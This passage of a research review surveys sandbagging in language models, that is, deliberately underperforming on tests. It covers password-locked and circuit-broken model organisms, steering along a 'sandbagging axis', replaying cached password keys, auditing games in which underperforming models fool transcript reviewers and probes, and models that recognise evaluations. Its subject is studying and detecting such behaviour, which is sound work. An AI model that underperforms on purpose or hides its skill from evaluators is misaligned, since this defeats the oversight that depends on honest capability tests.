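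Le and colleagues then tried setting the activations' position along a direction to a fixed value instead of adding a fixed amount. In eleven password-locked models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, this edit recovered 94% to 101% of the gap on multiple-choice questions, about as much as fine-tuning. On password-locked models that Hofstätter's group had released, it recovered 99% and 94% in two versions of Mistral-7B, but only 44% in Gemma-2-9B. It did not restore coherent text in circuit-broken models.

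This is better evidence than fast fine-tuning that the skill was there all along. The edit changes no weights and writes the same values for every question, so it cannot supply the answers. However, it requires examples of the model's activations when the model answers honestly. The researchers could get these with the password, but an outside tester would need another way to make the model perform well.

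### Why unlocking and teaching can look alike

Greenblatt and colleagues knew the skill was present because they had hidden it themselves. With an ordinary model, a tester sees only a low score before training and a high score afterwards. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a hidden skill and a missing one can give the same starting score, and that both elicitation and teaching can raise it. They propose looking at how much the model has to learn during training.

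Their measure treats prediction as compression. A model that gives the correct answer probability q needs −log₂ q bits to encode it, so confident correct predictions are cheap. The excess description length, or EDL, is

EDL = (bits needed for each training answer, just before the model trains on it) − n × (average bits per new answer after training)

where the first term is a sum over all n training answers. Consider two invented models that begin by guessing on four-way multiple-choice questions, at two bits per answer, and end at 0.1 bits after 100 examples:

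| | Hidden skill | No skill |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the first answer | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Cost of later answers | 0.1 bits each | falls steadily to 0.1 bits |
| Total for 100 training answers | 11.9 bits | 105 bits |
| 100 new answers after training | 10 bits | 10 bits |
| EDL | 1.9 bits | 95 bits |

The two models have the same scores before and after, but the one without the skill absorbed 50 times as much information.

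A single example can be enough if the model already has a few ways of responding and training only has to select the right one for the task. For example, the right response to "What is 2 + 2?" could be "4" or "a simple addition problem". Selecting one of 16 such possibilities takes only four bits of information. Real training is much less efficient, since each MMLU answer carries up to two bits and the locked models still needed hundreds of answers.

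*Bits That Count* reports that eliciting a skill takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching it to a comparable level. In *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters can store at most 200 characters of plain text, which leaves little room for a new skill.

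Donoway and colleagues warn that models learn answer formats quickly. If a test marks "The answer is 7" wrong because only "7" counts as correct, scores will improve suddenly during training for reasons that have little to do with the skill. They recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer. The amount of information also depends on the training method, so two models can be compared fairly only if both receive the same training.

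### The same training for a model that never had the skill

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) provides such a control for knowledge. It trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with and without documents that its filters flagged as relevant to dual-use biology. The filtered models substantially resisted learning the missing subject during up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of later training. Earlier methods that suppress knowledge in a finished model typically fail within several hundred steps. This more than tenfold gap supports the idea that models recover suppressed knowledge faster than they learn knowledge they never had.

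Other work on suppression supports this. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) recovered at least 88% of models' original accuracy after applying several methods meant to make them forget, and concluded that the methods had hidden much of the knowledge without removing it. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) also uses models trained without the relevant data as its standard of comparison.

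These controls work better for facts than for skills. A developer can filter out most documents about a subject, but it's much harder to filter out everything that helps a model plan or debug. The filtered biology models could still use the missing information when it appeared in the prompt, so an agent with a search tool might succeed at a task it couldn't do from its weights alone.

The most closely matched models come from a study of tendencies. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) describes five pairs of trained Qwen3-8B models. One model in each pair misbehaved, for instance by ignoring an obvious danger in a user's plan, but only when the system prompt implied that nobody would review its reply. Its partner saw the same kinds of prompt and always behaved well. Ten attempts to tell the two apart through prompting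 failed.

The researchers then trained both models in each pair on 450 open examples of the bad behaviour, updating a random fraction of the trainable weights. When they updated 5% of these weights, the model with the hidden tendency showed the behaviour more strongly than its partner in all five pairs. When they updated too few, neither model learned anything, and when they updated all of them, the difference between the models disappeared. A test that allows too much training can therefore miss a hidden tendency.

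The method also worked on a tendency that nobody had planted. In earlier prompt searches, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes claimed to have run code it never ran, but no prompts were found that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. Training 10% of the weights separated the first behaviour from the other two. Training 5% brought false claims to 64% of their level after unrestricted training, and the other two behaviours to 0% of theirs.

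Slow learning therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a skill is missing. Both models in each of Kane's pairs could produce the bad replies, but they differed in when they were inclined to, and they learned at different speeds. This suggests that learning speed depends on propensity as well as competence. The toy models locked from the start also had the skill, yet they needed two to four times as much data. The lock alone could explain a difference of that size. A factor of ten or more is harder to explain without missing knowledge, but these figures are only a rough guide because the studies used very different models and tasks.

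### Learning when to use a skill

Training for reasoning raises the same question on a larger scale. A base model, trained only to predict text, does much worse at mathematics than a "thinking" model made by training it further. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) ask whether this further training adds new skills, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal, or mainly teaches the model when to use skills it already has.

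The researchers built a hybrid of the base model and the thinking model. They used a small sparse autoencoder to sort the thinking model's reasoning into 5 to 15 kinds of step, then trained a vector for each kind that pushes the base model towards it. In the hybrid, the base model writes the text while the thinking model runs alongside. Where the two models predict different next tokens, the researchers use the thinking model's activations to identify which kind of step is due and add the corresponding vector to the base model. If the hybrid does nearly as well as the thinking model, the base model could probably already carry out the steps.

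The table shows accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, for six of the nine pairs.

| Thinking model | Further training | Base | Hybrid | Thinking | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-1.5B | reinforcement learning | 39.1% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 83% |
| ORZ-7B | reinforcement learning | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% | 50% |
| ORZ-32B | reinforcement learning | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
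| R1-Distill-1.5B | imitation of a stronger model | 66.5% | 68.1% | 93.4% | 6% |
| R1-Distill-32B | imitation of a stronger model | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | imitation, then reinforcement learning | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |

Across three mathematics benchmarks, the hybrids recovered an average of about 76% of the gap for the four models trained by reinforcement learning alone, and 11% for the other five. Venhoff and colleagues therefore limit the claim in their title to reinforcement learning, and conclude that imitating a stronger model teaches a model new ways of reasoning.

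The controls support part of this account. In two of the reinforcement-learning pairs, choosing the kind of step at random cut recovery from about 77% to 20–28%, and using random vectors made the hybrid worse than the base model. In the successful pairs, the researchers steered only about 5–12% of tokens, too few for the steering to supply whole solutions.

However, the smallest models and the easiest benchmark raise the 76% average considerably. On the two harder benchmarks, the hybrids for the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models recovered only 49% to 60%. All the benchmarks were mathematical. Venhoff and colleagues also trained the vectors to reproduce the thinking model's next token, so the vectors may have carried over some of what that model had learned. They acknowledge that low recovery in the imitation-trained models could equally mean that the search for vectors failed.

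Even if the account is right, learning "when" to use a skill can change competence as well as propensity. The inclination to check a result is a propensity with respect to checking, but a model that checks at the right moments solves more problems, so it is more competent at mathematics. The same holds for an agent that knows how to run a test suite but seldom does so before handing in its code. Whether training changed competence or propensity can therefore depend on whether we consider the single step or the whole task.

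### Almost no agents

Most of these experiments score a single response. Greenblatt and colleagues hid models' skills at coding, mathematics, explaining bugs and answering multiple-choice questions, and they note that such fine-tuning does not show what a model could gain from tools or agent software. Le and colleagues tested multiple-choice questions and code generation, and O'Brien and colleagues used single-turn questions. The main exceptions are one of Jang and colleagues' tasks, which gives the model a simulated search tool, and *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, which includes hacking exercises in its evaluations. The team that built the sandbagging models for those games expected sandbagging to be harder to detect in agentic settings.

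Recovery on single answers may not carry over to long tasks. Suppose training weakens a lock until it takes effect on only 2% of steps. A test with one answer per question would barely detect the lock, but an agent would have only a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of completing 50 steps without it interfering. If one deliberate error is enough to ruin the task, the agent would fail most of the time.

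## Where the intention to underperform sits in the network

A few demonstrations can bring back a skill that a model withholds, so the weights must still contain both the skill and something that suppresses it. Researchers can override this suppression in most of the sandbagging models they have built by resetting the activations along one direction at one layer. The edit fails on models trained with one method, which ties the suppression to the computation of the answer. It is unclear what some of these models are doing, since a small model told to do badly may just favour one answer letter.

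### Written early, read late

Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, built 48 sandbagging models from Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B. They installed the behaviour with four kinds of "lock":

- A prompt lock tells the model to give wrong answers.
- A fine-tuned lock makes the model answer correctly only when the prompt contains a password, as in the models that Greenblatt and colleagues opened by fine-tuning.
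- A reinforcement-learning lock comes from rewarding wrong answers when the prompt announces an evaluation, and right answers otherwise.
- A circuit-broken lock adds a second round of training to a password lock, which changes the model's activations whenever the password is missing.

The models answered four-option school science questions with a single letter. Every model could still answer well in its honest condition, so the researchers knew how far below its ability it scored when underperforming.

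To find where a lock acts, Tan and colleagues ran each model on 40 questions in its honest condition and again in its locked condition. At each layer, they took the difference between the two conditions' mean activations at the last prompt token and called its direction the sandbagging axis. They treated everything perpendicular to this axis, including the model's information about the question and the answer, as a separate channel.

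In the researchers' causal model, early layers detect the cue, such as a missing password, and write a value onto the axis. A later layer reads that value together with the rest of the activation and selects an answer. The answer then reaches the output through a channel other than the axis, and the value no longer matters. Erasing the value therefore changes the answer only after the last write to the axis and before the later layer reads it.

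The edit that erases the note is the one Le and colleagues used on password-locked models, which sets the value along the axis to its honest average. The causal model predicts that this edit works at a single layer ℓ only if

last write ≤ ℓ ≤ first commit

which Tan and colleagues call the window rule. They measure success by recovery, the share of the gap between locked and honest accuracy that the edit closes.

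A hypothetical model scores 95% when honest and 5% when locked. The last write to its axis is at layer 12, and the first commit reads the activations at layer 18.

| Layer edited | What happens next | Accuracy | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | later layers write the locked value back | 5% | 0 |
| 15 | the commit reads the honest value | 86% | 0.81/0.90 = 0.9 |
| 22 | the answer is already in the other channel | 5% | 0 |

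An edit that only made this model guess at random would raise its accuracy to about 25%, a recovery of 0.20/0.90 ≈ 0.22. A small recovery is therefore weak evidence that an edit has restored a suppressed skill.

### One edit is usually enough

Tan and colleagues chose the layer to edit on one set of questions and measured recovery on another. They counted a single edit as sufficient if recovery reached 0.7.

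| Lock | Qwen2.5-7B, median recovery | Llama-3-8B, median recovery | Mistral-7B, median recovery | Runs where one edit sufficed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 3 of 3 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 12 of 15 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 13 of 15 |
| Circuit-broken | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 of 15 |

Excluding the circuit-broken models, one edit was enough to restore performance in 28 of 33 runs, with a median recovery of 96%. The models with fine-tuned locks had scored only 0% to 4% while locked, far below the 25% expected from guessing, so they must have been using information about the right answer to avoid it. Since the edit cannot supply answers, these results are strong evidence that the skill was intact and that the lock acted on something separate from it. They show only half of a double dissociation, because nobody has tried to damage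 the skill while leaving the value on the axis unchanged.

The edit also transferred to OpenBookQA, another set of science questions. With the same axis and layer, it was enough in 25 of the 33 runs, and median recovery was 0.82.

Editing more layers did not always help. In 11 of the 33 runs, resetting the axis throughout the upper two thirds of the network recovered less than resetting it at the one chosen layer. In two Qwen models, recovery fell from nearly 1 to 0.44 and 0.57. Repeated edits probably disturb the computation that produces the answer.

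### How well the window rule fits

The layer that wrote most strongly to the axis was a good predictor of where a single edit would work best. Across the 33 runs, the correlation between the positions of these two layers was 0.84, and in the median run the best edit was one layer after the largest write.

The rule also explains some of the failures. In one Qwen model with a reinforcement-learning lock, the first commit came near layer 24, but writes to the axis continued to layer 26. So no layer was both after the last write and before the first commit, and a single edit recovered only 44%. Resetting the axis at every layer in the upper two thirds recovered 95%, as the causal model predicts if each commit must read an honest value.

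The evidence for the exact window is weaker. To locate the commit, Tan and colleagues ignored the axis and measured how far activations cluster by the letter the model goes on to choose:

ratio = (mean distance between questions with the same letter) / (mean distance between questions with different letters)

A ratio near 1 means there is no trace of the answer yet, and the researchers estimate that the first commit occurs where the ratio drops most sharply. In 13 of the 28 successful runs, a single edit still worked in at least one layer past that point, which violates the rule.

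The clearest exceptions are three Mistral models with fine-tuned locks. Their activations separated by answer most sharply at layers 16 to 19, but the largest write to the axis came at layers 27 to 30, and only edits there restored the skill. The estimate of where these models commit to an answer may be wrong. Or they may work out an answer first and apply the lock afterwards, in which case the intention to underperform sits late in the network.

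### What the axis stands for

The contrast that defines the "sandbagging axis" also separates prompts that contain the password from prompts that don't, so the axis could represent the presence of the password rather than an intention to underperform. Resetting it could then have much the same effect as typing in the password.

Le and colleagues found nearly perpendicular axes for prompted and fine-tuned sandbagging, and an axis fitted to one did not recover the abilities withheld under the other. Within one type of sandbagging, though, an axis fitted on school science questions also recovered withheld knowledge about hazardous topics. The axis therefore depends on how researchers induced the sandbagging and very little on which skill the model withholds. This supports a separation between competence and propensity, because one axis can control the withholding of different skills. But it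 counts against a single representation of the intention to underperform shared by all sandbagging models.

The value along the axis acts like a switch. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, Le and colleagues found that it averaged −28 when the model was locked and +68 when it had the password. When they edited the activations, accuracy stayed low until the value reached roughly +31, about 61% of the way from the locked average to the unlocked one, and then rose steeply. Ablating the axis sets the value to 0, only 29% of the way, and recovered just 26% of the lost accuracy. Ablation alone would therefore make this direction seem much less important than it is.

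Directions other than the axis can also open these locks. In *Activation Flow*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) looked for one without using any honest activations. For each of up to 40 questions with known answers, they set a target in which the correct letter's score is 5 higher than the others. They searched for one vector that moves the scores towards all the targets when added to every question's activations at one layer. The best version used only the five directions with the strongest effect on the scores, to keep the vector from fitting individual questions.

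Edits along new directions raised the average accuracy of six locked models on new questions from 5% to 85%, compared with 92% for the honest models. These directions were nearly perpendicular to the honest-minus-locked axes, with a median absolute cosine of 0.05, yet they also unlocked two fine-tuned models on which the original axis failed. A single vector cannot hold the answers to new questions, so these edits must also have released skills the models already had. The intention to underperform therefore doesn't lie along a unique direction, even in models where resetting one direction is enough to remove it.

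### When the intention and the answer arrive together

Circuit breaking adds a second round of training to a model that is already password-locked. In layers from 30% to 80% of the way through the network, this training pushes activations away from their earlier values when the password is missing and keeps them where they were when it is present. Each of these layers therefore changes the value on the axis and the rest of the activation in the same step, so no edit can come between the intention and the answer. Resetting the axis across the upper two thirds of the network recovered at most 9% in any of the 15 circuit-broken models.

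Without the password, the circuit-broken models scored 20% to 33%, close to guessing, while the fine-tuned locks scored almost zero. This suggests a deeper difference between them, because a model that guesses may never have worked out the right answer. If so, when the password is missing, the circuit-broken models lack both the inclination to answer and a working computation to produce the answer.

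This is the clearest case of entanglement among these locks. The second round of training may also have damaged competence. Two of the 15 circuit-broken models scored 59% and 67% with the password, while every model with a fine-tuned lock scored at least 83%.

The same three base models can thus represent competence and propensity separately or together, depending on how they learned to underperform. It is therefore risky to generalise from one kind of sandbagging model to others, including any that might learn to sandbag without anyone intending it.

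### Why replaying the password works

Tan and colleagues could still restore the circuit-broken models' skill by replaying the password's effect on attention. When a transformer processes a token, each attention head compares a query from that token with a key from every earlier token, then adds up those tokens' values, weighted by how well their keys match the query. A password at the start of a prompt can affect later tokens only through its keys and values.

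The researchers ran each model once on the password and stored the keys and values from every layer. They then ran the model on questions without the password, inserted the stored keys and values into each layer's attention, and gave the question's tokens the positions they would have had after the password.

This has to work. The question's tokens enter the first layer exactly as they would in the honest prompt, so their queries, keys and values are the same. With the stored keys and values added, attention returns the same result, so the next layer also receives the same input. The same holds for every later layer, so every letter gets the same score and recovery is full. In practice, rounding errors changed up to 2% of answers, and recovery was 1.00 for both kinds of password lock in all three models.

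The method works where resetting the axis fails because it recreates the conditions under which the model computes the answer normally, so it doesn't have to separate the intention from the answer. Its success is therefore not evidence that the two are separate, since it has the same effect as typing the password.

The experiment does show that the models had learned their locks loosely, since inputs that an ordinary password check would reject still recovered at least part of the skill. Stored keys and values from a password with the wrong digits, or from an unrelated word in the same format, worked as well as those from the real password. Dropping the marks around the password cut recovery to between 0.6 and 0.7, and using only its first few tokens recovered part of the skill.

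### Groups of attention heads

In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) looked for sandbagging in how attention heads work together. They borrowed a neuroscience method that treats brain regions as a network and links regions whose activity rises and falls together. They prompted Mistral-24B, Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-OSS-20B either to answer correctly or to give wrong answers.

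The researchers recorded each attention head's output at the last prompt token on 400 exam questions. They linked the 25% of head pairs whose outputs varied together most strongly. They used a separate set of honest runs to sort the heads into groups with many internal links, then measured how many of each head's possible links stayed within its own group.

Sandbagging lowered the share of links within groups in all 16 comparisons (four sorting methods on each of four models), by 0.31 to 1.66 percentage points. In Mistral-24B, for example, the share fell from 7.0% to 5.9% under one method. Because the number of links was fixed, sandbagging must have shifted some of them from within groups to between groups. Rewording the honest prompt changed the share by at most 0.24 points. In the two models where the researchers tried it, telling the model to guess or to refuse also had less effect than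 telling it to sandbag.

They then disabled the heads that had lost the most links within their groups, by setting those heads' outputs to zero at the last prompt token. Accuracy under the sandbagging prompt rose from 24% to 53% in Mistral-24B and from 27% to 65% in Qwen3-32B. Disabling the same number of random heads left it at 22% and 27%. In all 16 combinations, disabling the selected heads recovered more accuracy than disabling random ones did on average. Honest accuracy fell by at most 1.25 points, so the edit changed propensity and left competence almost intact.

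These heads clearly matter for prompted sandbagging, but the lost links may be a by-product of it. Niyigaba and colleagues say they have not established a causal relationship between the networks and the tendency to sandbag. The selected heads might only carry the instruction to fail from the start of the prompt to its last token. Disabling them would then have much the same effect as deleting the instruction.

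In password-locked and circuit-broken versions of Mistral, disabling heads added at most 1.4 points to the accuracy that other elicitation methods had reached. Training small adjustments to the selected heads on correct answers worked better. This brought the two password-locked models to about 52%, compared with 28% and 18% for full fine-tuning, and the two circuit-broken models to 57% and 39%. A circuit-broken skill can therefore be recovered, but this seems to take more than disabling heads.

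### Recognising a test

If a model underperforms because it has recognised a test, changing its internal representation of being tested should restore its performance. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) tried this on Llama-3.3-70B in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*. They built a direction by contrasting "yes" and "no" answers to whether the model was being evaluated. This direction distinguished test prompts from prompts in ordinary use with an AUROC of 0.816.

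On 1,000 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, the model scored 58.6% normally and 15.6% when the prompt told it to sandbag. Steering with the probes for evaluation awareness recovered less than 5% of the difference. Adding a short suffix about deployment to the prompt recovered 83%.

Steering with features from a sparse autoencoder recovered up to 25% of the accuracy lost to sandbagging, only slightly more than random guessing would. Guessing among four options gives 25% accuracy, which amounts to a recovery of (25 − 15.6)/(58.6 − 15.6), or about 22%. A feature for Japanese emoticons, which has no obvious connection with sandbagging, also recovered about 22%. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that these edits may only have added noise.

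The researchers suggest that Llama does not use its representation of being tested when it sandbags on these questions. This is plausible because the prompt told the model to do badly, so it did not need to infer this from the setting. The steering may also have been too weak. They normalised the vectors and tried multiples only up to 1, while the locked and honest states in Le and colleagues' Qwen model were 96 units apart. Either way, the result is little evidence about a model that notices a test and decides on its own to underperform.

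### Choosing a letter instead of avoiding the answer

All these experiments are easiest to interpret if a sandbagging model works out the right answer and then avoids it. In *Below-Chance Blindness*, Cacioli (2026) tested whether small models do this. The method, which psychologists use to detect faked memory loss, is to look for scores well below the guessing rate.

Cacioli told three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters to underperform on 2,000 questions with ten options each. No model scored significantly below the guessing rate of 10% in any of four subjects, and the lowest score was 15.6%. Qwen-2.5-7B and Phi-3.5-mini mostly ignored the instruction. Llama-3-8B followed it, largely by choosing the fifth and sixth options, E and F, for 58% of its answers. On physics questions where E was correct, its accuracy rose 33 points when Cacioli told it to do badly.

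When the models were told to pick the least likely answer, Qwen's accuracy fell to between 2% and 12%, depending on the subject, and Phi's fell to between 3% and 8%. These two models could therefore avoid right answers, but did not do so when told to underperform. Llama did underperform when told to, but its accuracy did not fall below the guessing rate even with the more explicit instruction. Sandbagging takes a skill of its own, and a model can have either the skill or the inclination without the other.

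The preference for E might have come from the order of the options, so Cacioli (2026), in *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, rotated them and ran the test again. Llama chose E on 51% of the original questions and 50% of the rotated ones. But it chose the same letter for both versions of a question only 37% of the time, below the 50% threshold Cacioli had set in advance for a purely positional strategy.

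The content of the options still had some influence. Llama chose E 72% of the time when E was correct. If E was correct on about a tenth of the questions, Llama must have chosen it on about 47% of the others. Its knowledge made it more likely to choose the right answer, whereas a model avoiding right answers would have chosen E less often when it was correct.

Something similar happened in Tan and colleagues' experiments, where 10 of the 15 models trained by reinforcement learning gave the same letter to every question while locked. The axis in those models may encode little more than a preference for one letter. Resetting it still restored the skill in nearly all of them, which is evidence that the skill survived, but the edit may have removed something simpler than an intention to underperform.

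Training a model to score lower can produce the same shortcut. In *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?*, Gan, Liang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on a weaker model's answers and varied the strength of the change. At the strongest settings, up to 97% of its new errors on multiple-choice questions were the letter D. Two Llama models trained the same way favored A. In Qwen, the training had mostly added a nearly constant amount to the score for D, and subtracting that amount recovered more than half of the lost accuracy. Much of the apparent loss of competence therefore came from a single offset near the output, as in the models that Villuri and colleagues found always answering "yes".

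Larger models can underperform by avoiding the right answers, which Cacioli's small models did not do. Gan and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to answer at set fractions of their ability. Both models were poor at hitting these targets. When asked for 60%, both still scored above 90%, and when asked for 40%, they fell to 22% and 13%. Lower requests brought both down to 1.2%. Giving the same letter every time would score much higher than that, so these models were avoiding the right answers, and the positional shortcut is not a general feature of sandbagging.

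### Meaning to fail and answering correctly

A model may also state in its reasoning that it will fail and then give the right answer. Chaudhary (2026), in *Finding Ceiling of Evaluation-Awareness*, measured how often GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.3-70B did this, using problems that the models had solved under normal conditions and for which their reasoning later showed signs of intending to fail.

| Task | GPT-4o-mini, still correct | Llama-3.3-70B, still correct |
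|---|---|---|
| Simple arithmetic | 4% | 8% |
| Mathematics word problems | 42% | 24% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 78% | 42% |
| Writing code | 63% | 0% |

Chaudhary argues that failing on purpose is easy only when a wrong answer takes little work to produce. After working out a sum, a model can pick another option, but in code it has to insert a mistake that breaks the program. GPT-4o-mini sometimes described a bug it planned to add and then submitted correct code, while Llama failed every problem.

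The gap may be smaller than these figures show. The classifier counted reasoning as showing an intention to fail whenever it detected either strategic behaviour or mere awareness of the evaluation, so some of the models may never have planned to fail. In one of Chaudhary's examples, the model writes that it will choose option B but submits the number for option A, which is correct. It may have converted the letter to the wrong number. Even so, a model's stated intention doesn't reliably predict whether it will underperform.

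Chaudhary also replaced the reasoning in 2,419 deliberate failures with reasoning from a normal run, which restored the right answer in more than 99% of cases. This is weak evidence about what caused the failures, because reasoning from a normal run usually contains the right answer. But it raises the possibility that, in models that reason before answering, some of the intention to underperform is in the text they have already written. The experiments on the sandbagging axis could not detect this, because the models they tested answered immediately with a letter.

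### Beyond multiple choice

Nearly all of this evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, which suit the causal model unusually well because the language model makes one choice, at one token, from four known options. An agent makes many choices over a long task, so an edit that unlocks the model's ability for one choice might come too early or too late for the next.

Le and colleagues extended their edit to code, where a model has to write a whole program. The edit restored withheld coding skill in three models specialised for programming, but it was unreliable in the general model Qwen3-4B and made its text less fluent. Simply ablating the direction also recovered much of the skill, so the skill may have been easier to unlock in these models.

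Tool calls may also fail in a different way. When Gan and colleagues applied their training to tool use, the model could not use a single letter as a shortcut. It made errors in much the same parts of the call as a smaller model from the same family, and at similar rates. They could not confirm this in Llama, because the only weaker Llama model they could imitate was too poor at calling tools. *Propensities Please* (2026) tests for sandbagging on data-analysis questions, which are closer to agents' work, but nobody has yet located a sandbagging axis in a model that underperforms over a long task with tools.

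## What the findings mean for capability tests, propensity tests and monitoring

Before releasing a model, a developer tries to find out whether it could do serious harm and whether it would. If competence and propensity separate inside the model, these questions are easier to answer, but the answers can also become outdated more easily. In experiments so far, most withheld skills return after one edit to the activations or a few demonstrations, but a lock made with circuit breaking resists the edit. A tester with an unfamiliar model doesn't know which case applies, so they have to allow for both.

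### If the two separate

A tester who can change propensity without affecting competence can neutralise a model's unwillingness and then measure its skill at full effort. A developer with the same ability can make the model less willing to do harm without making it much less useful. Chua and colleagues came close to this when they cut successful jailbreaks by more than three quarters and left average capability scores almost unchanged.

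A suppressed skill remains available to anyone who can lift the suppression. A little harmful training undid Chua's protection. A company that runs a model on its own servers can control who trains it and monitor how people use it. Once the company publishes the weights, it can do neither, so the model's competence becomes a better guide to the danger than its refusal rate.

Suppression can also weaken by accident. Training only on weak answers slightly weakened it in some of Greenblatt's password-locked models, so a developer that fine-tunes a model after its safety tests may weaken suppression the tests relied on. Leaving a skill out of training, as with O'Brien's filtered biology models, lasts longer than suppressing it but isn't always feasible.

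### If they are entangled

When competence and propensity share a mechanism, training a model out of an inclination may also weaken the skill. That is a benefit if the skill is dangerous but a drawback if it has good uses. For example, a model trained never to probe a computer network might become worse at defending one.

Entanglement also makes test scores harder to interpret. Suppose a model scores 20% on a hacking test, and steering it towards making more attempts raises the score to 35%. If the steering also disturbed the model's computations, as strong edits often do, its competence is above 35%. If the tester then fine-tunes the original model on good solutions and it scores 60%, some of that gain may be new learning, so its competence before training may have been below 60%. The original competence therefore lies between 35% and 60%, provided that the steering supplied no answers and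 the training brought out all the competence the model already had.

A low score can be ambiguous even when nobody suspects a model of hiding anything. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes independent tests of Claude Fable 5, a model from Anthropic. Most evaluators used an interface that returned only a refusal when a prompt was flagged. They could count the task as a failure, which treats a refusal as a lack of skill, or have it retried on an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which gives Fable credit for another model's work. Some evaluators tried to measure Fable's capabilities alone, while others measured what a customer would get, including refusals and substitutions.

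### A contest between hiding a skill and finding it

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic tested whether auditors can tell a model that has a capability but doesn't use it from one that lacks it. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless given a password. A blue team of similar size had to identify the underperforming models without knowing how many there were.

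The blue team could compare the models with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model it knew to be honest. In the first phase, it had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try prompts and run probes for deception. In the second phase, it had 80 more person-hours and could also train the models on up to 16 good answers per test. The table shows its overall confidence that each model was sandbagging.

| Model | What it was | First phase | Second phase |
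|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | 70-billion-parameter model that imitated an 8-billion one on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | 70-billion-parameter model that underperformed only on hacking exercises with tools | 93% | 49% |
| Yew | honest 8-billion-parameter model, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |
| Maple | honest model that sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | honest model that overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |

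A verdict counted as correct if it was at least 90% for a sandbagging model or at most 50% for an honest one. By that standard, the blue team got one model right in the first phase and two in the second. After the first phase, it reported that Cedar was the only model fit to deploy.

Cedar and Yew show why reading transcripts failed. Yew was a copy of Llama-3.1-8B with extra layers that did nothing, so its low scores reflected low competence. The red team had trained Cedar to reproduce the same small model's next-word probabilities, so Cedar made the kind of mistakes a weaker model makes when it is trying. For example, when asked to count the musical instruments in a list, it wrote out a plausible list and answered 8, but it correctly answered 11 when given the password.

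Probes did better than transcripts. They correctly indicated deception in one sandbagging model across many tasks, but they also fired on the double negatives in other models. The blue team couldn't tell which signals to trust and gave the probes little weight. The red team had chosen tasks with tools partly because an agent can do them badly without saying anything false, so a deception probe has less to detect.

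Training on a single correct answer from the same test fully restored the performance of both sandbagging models. Training on other tests did not reliably help, nor did training the models to stop refusing. The blue team caught Cedar this way but ran out of time before training Oak on the hacking exercises. Later analysis showed that this would probably have exposed Oak too.

However, some honest models also improved. Baobab's score rose on a set of hard science questions, and Baobab and Yew both improved at noughts and crosses. A single example can show an honest model the expected format or a better approach, so a sudden rise doesn't prove that the model was holding back.

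How much that matters depends on the purpose of the test. Measuring competence requires only the model's best score, while measuring propensity requires knowing why the first score was low. Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training in the short term for removing possible sandbagging, but found it prone to false alarms when used to detect sandbagging. They warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag for their own reasons. The study had ten models across a trial and the main game, and one blue team, so it can't give reliable detection rates.

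### One letter or a whole answer

The answer format can also determine whether a test measures competence or propensity. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on WMDP, a benchmark of 3,668 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They gave both models each question in its original form, and again without the options so that the models had to write an answer.

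Both models refused a substantial share of the open questions, Llama more often than Qwen. They almost never refused multiple-choice versions, even of questions they had refused most of the time in open form. They were about as accurate on those questions as on ones they never refused, so they had knowledge that they declined to share when asked the open questions. Unlike most experiments on refusal, this one measured skill at the refused tasks themselves, at least for recognising the right answer.

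To find where in the model an answer forms, the researchers estimated what each layer would predict if it were the last. On multiple-choice questions, the probability of the correct letter in Llama rose sharply between layers 15 and 18, and a refusal stayed unlikely throughout. On open questions, the probability of a refusal rose gradually from about layer 11.

The two forms also differed along the refusal direction. For the questions Llama refused most often, the cosine similarity between the activations and this direction was 0.11 to 0.12 in the open form and about 0.035 with answer options. Harmless prompts scored about 0.03 and clearly harmful ones about 0.34, so even the open versions scored closer to harmless prompts than to clearly harmful ones.

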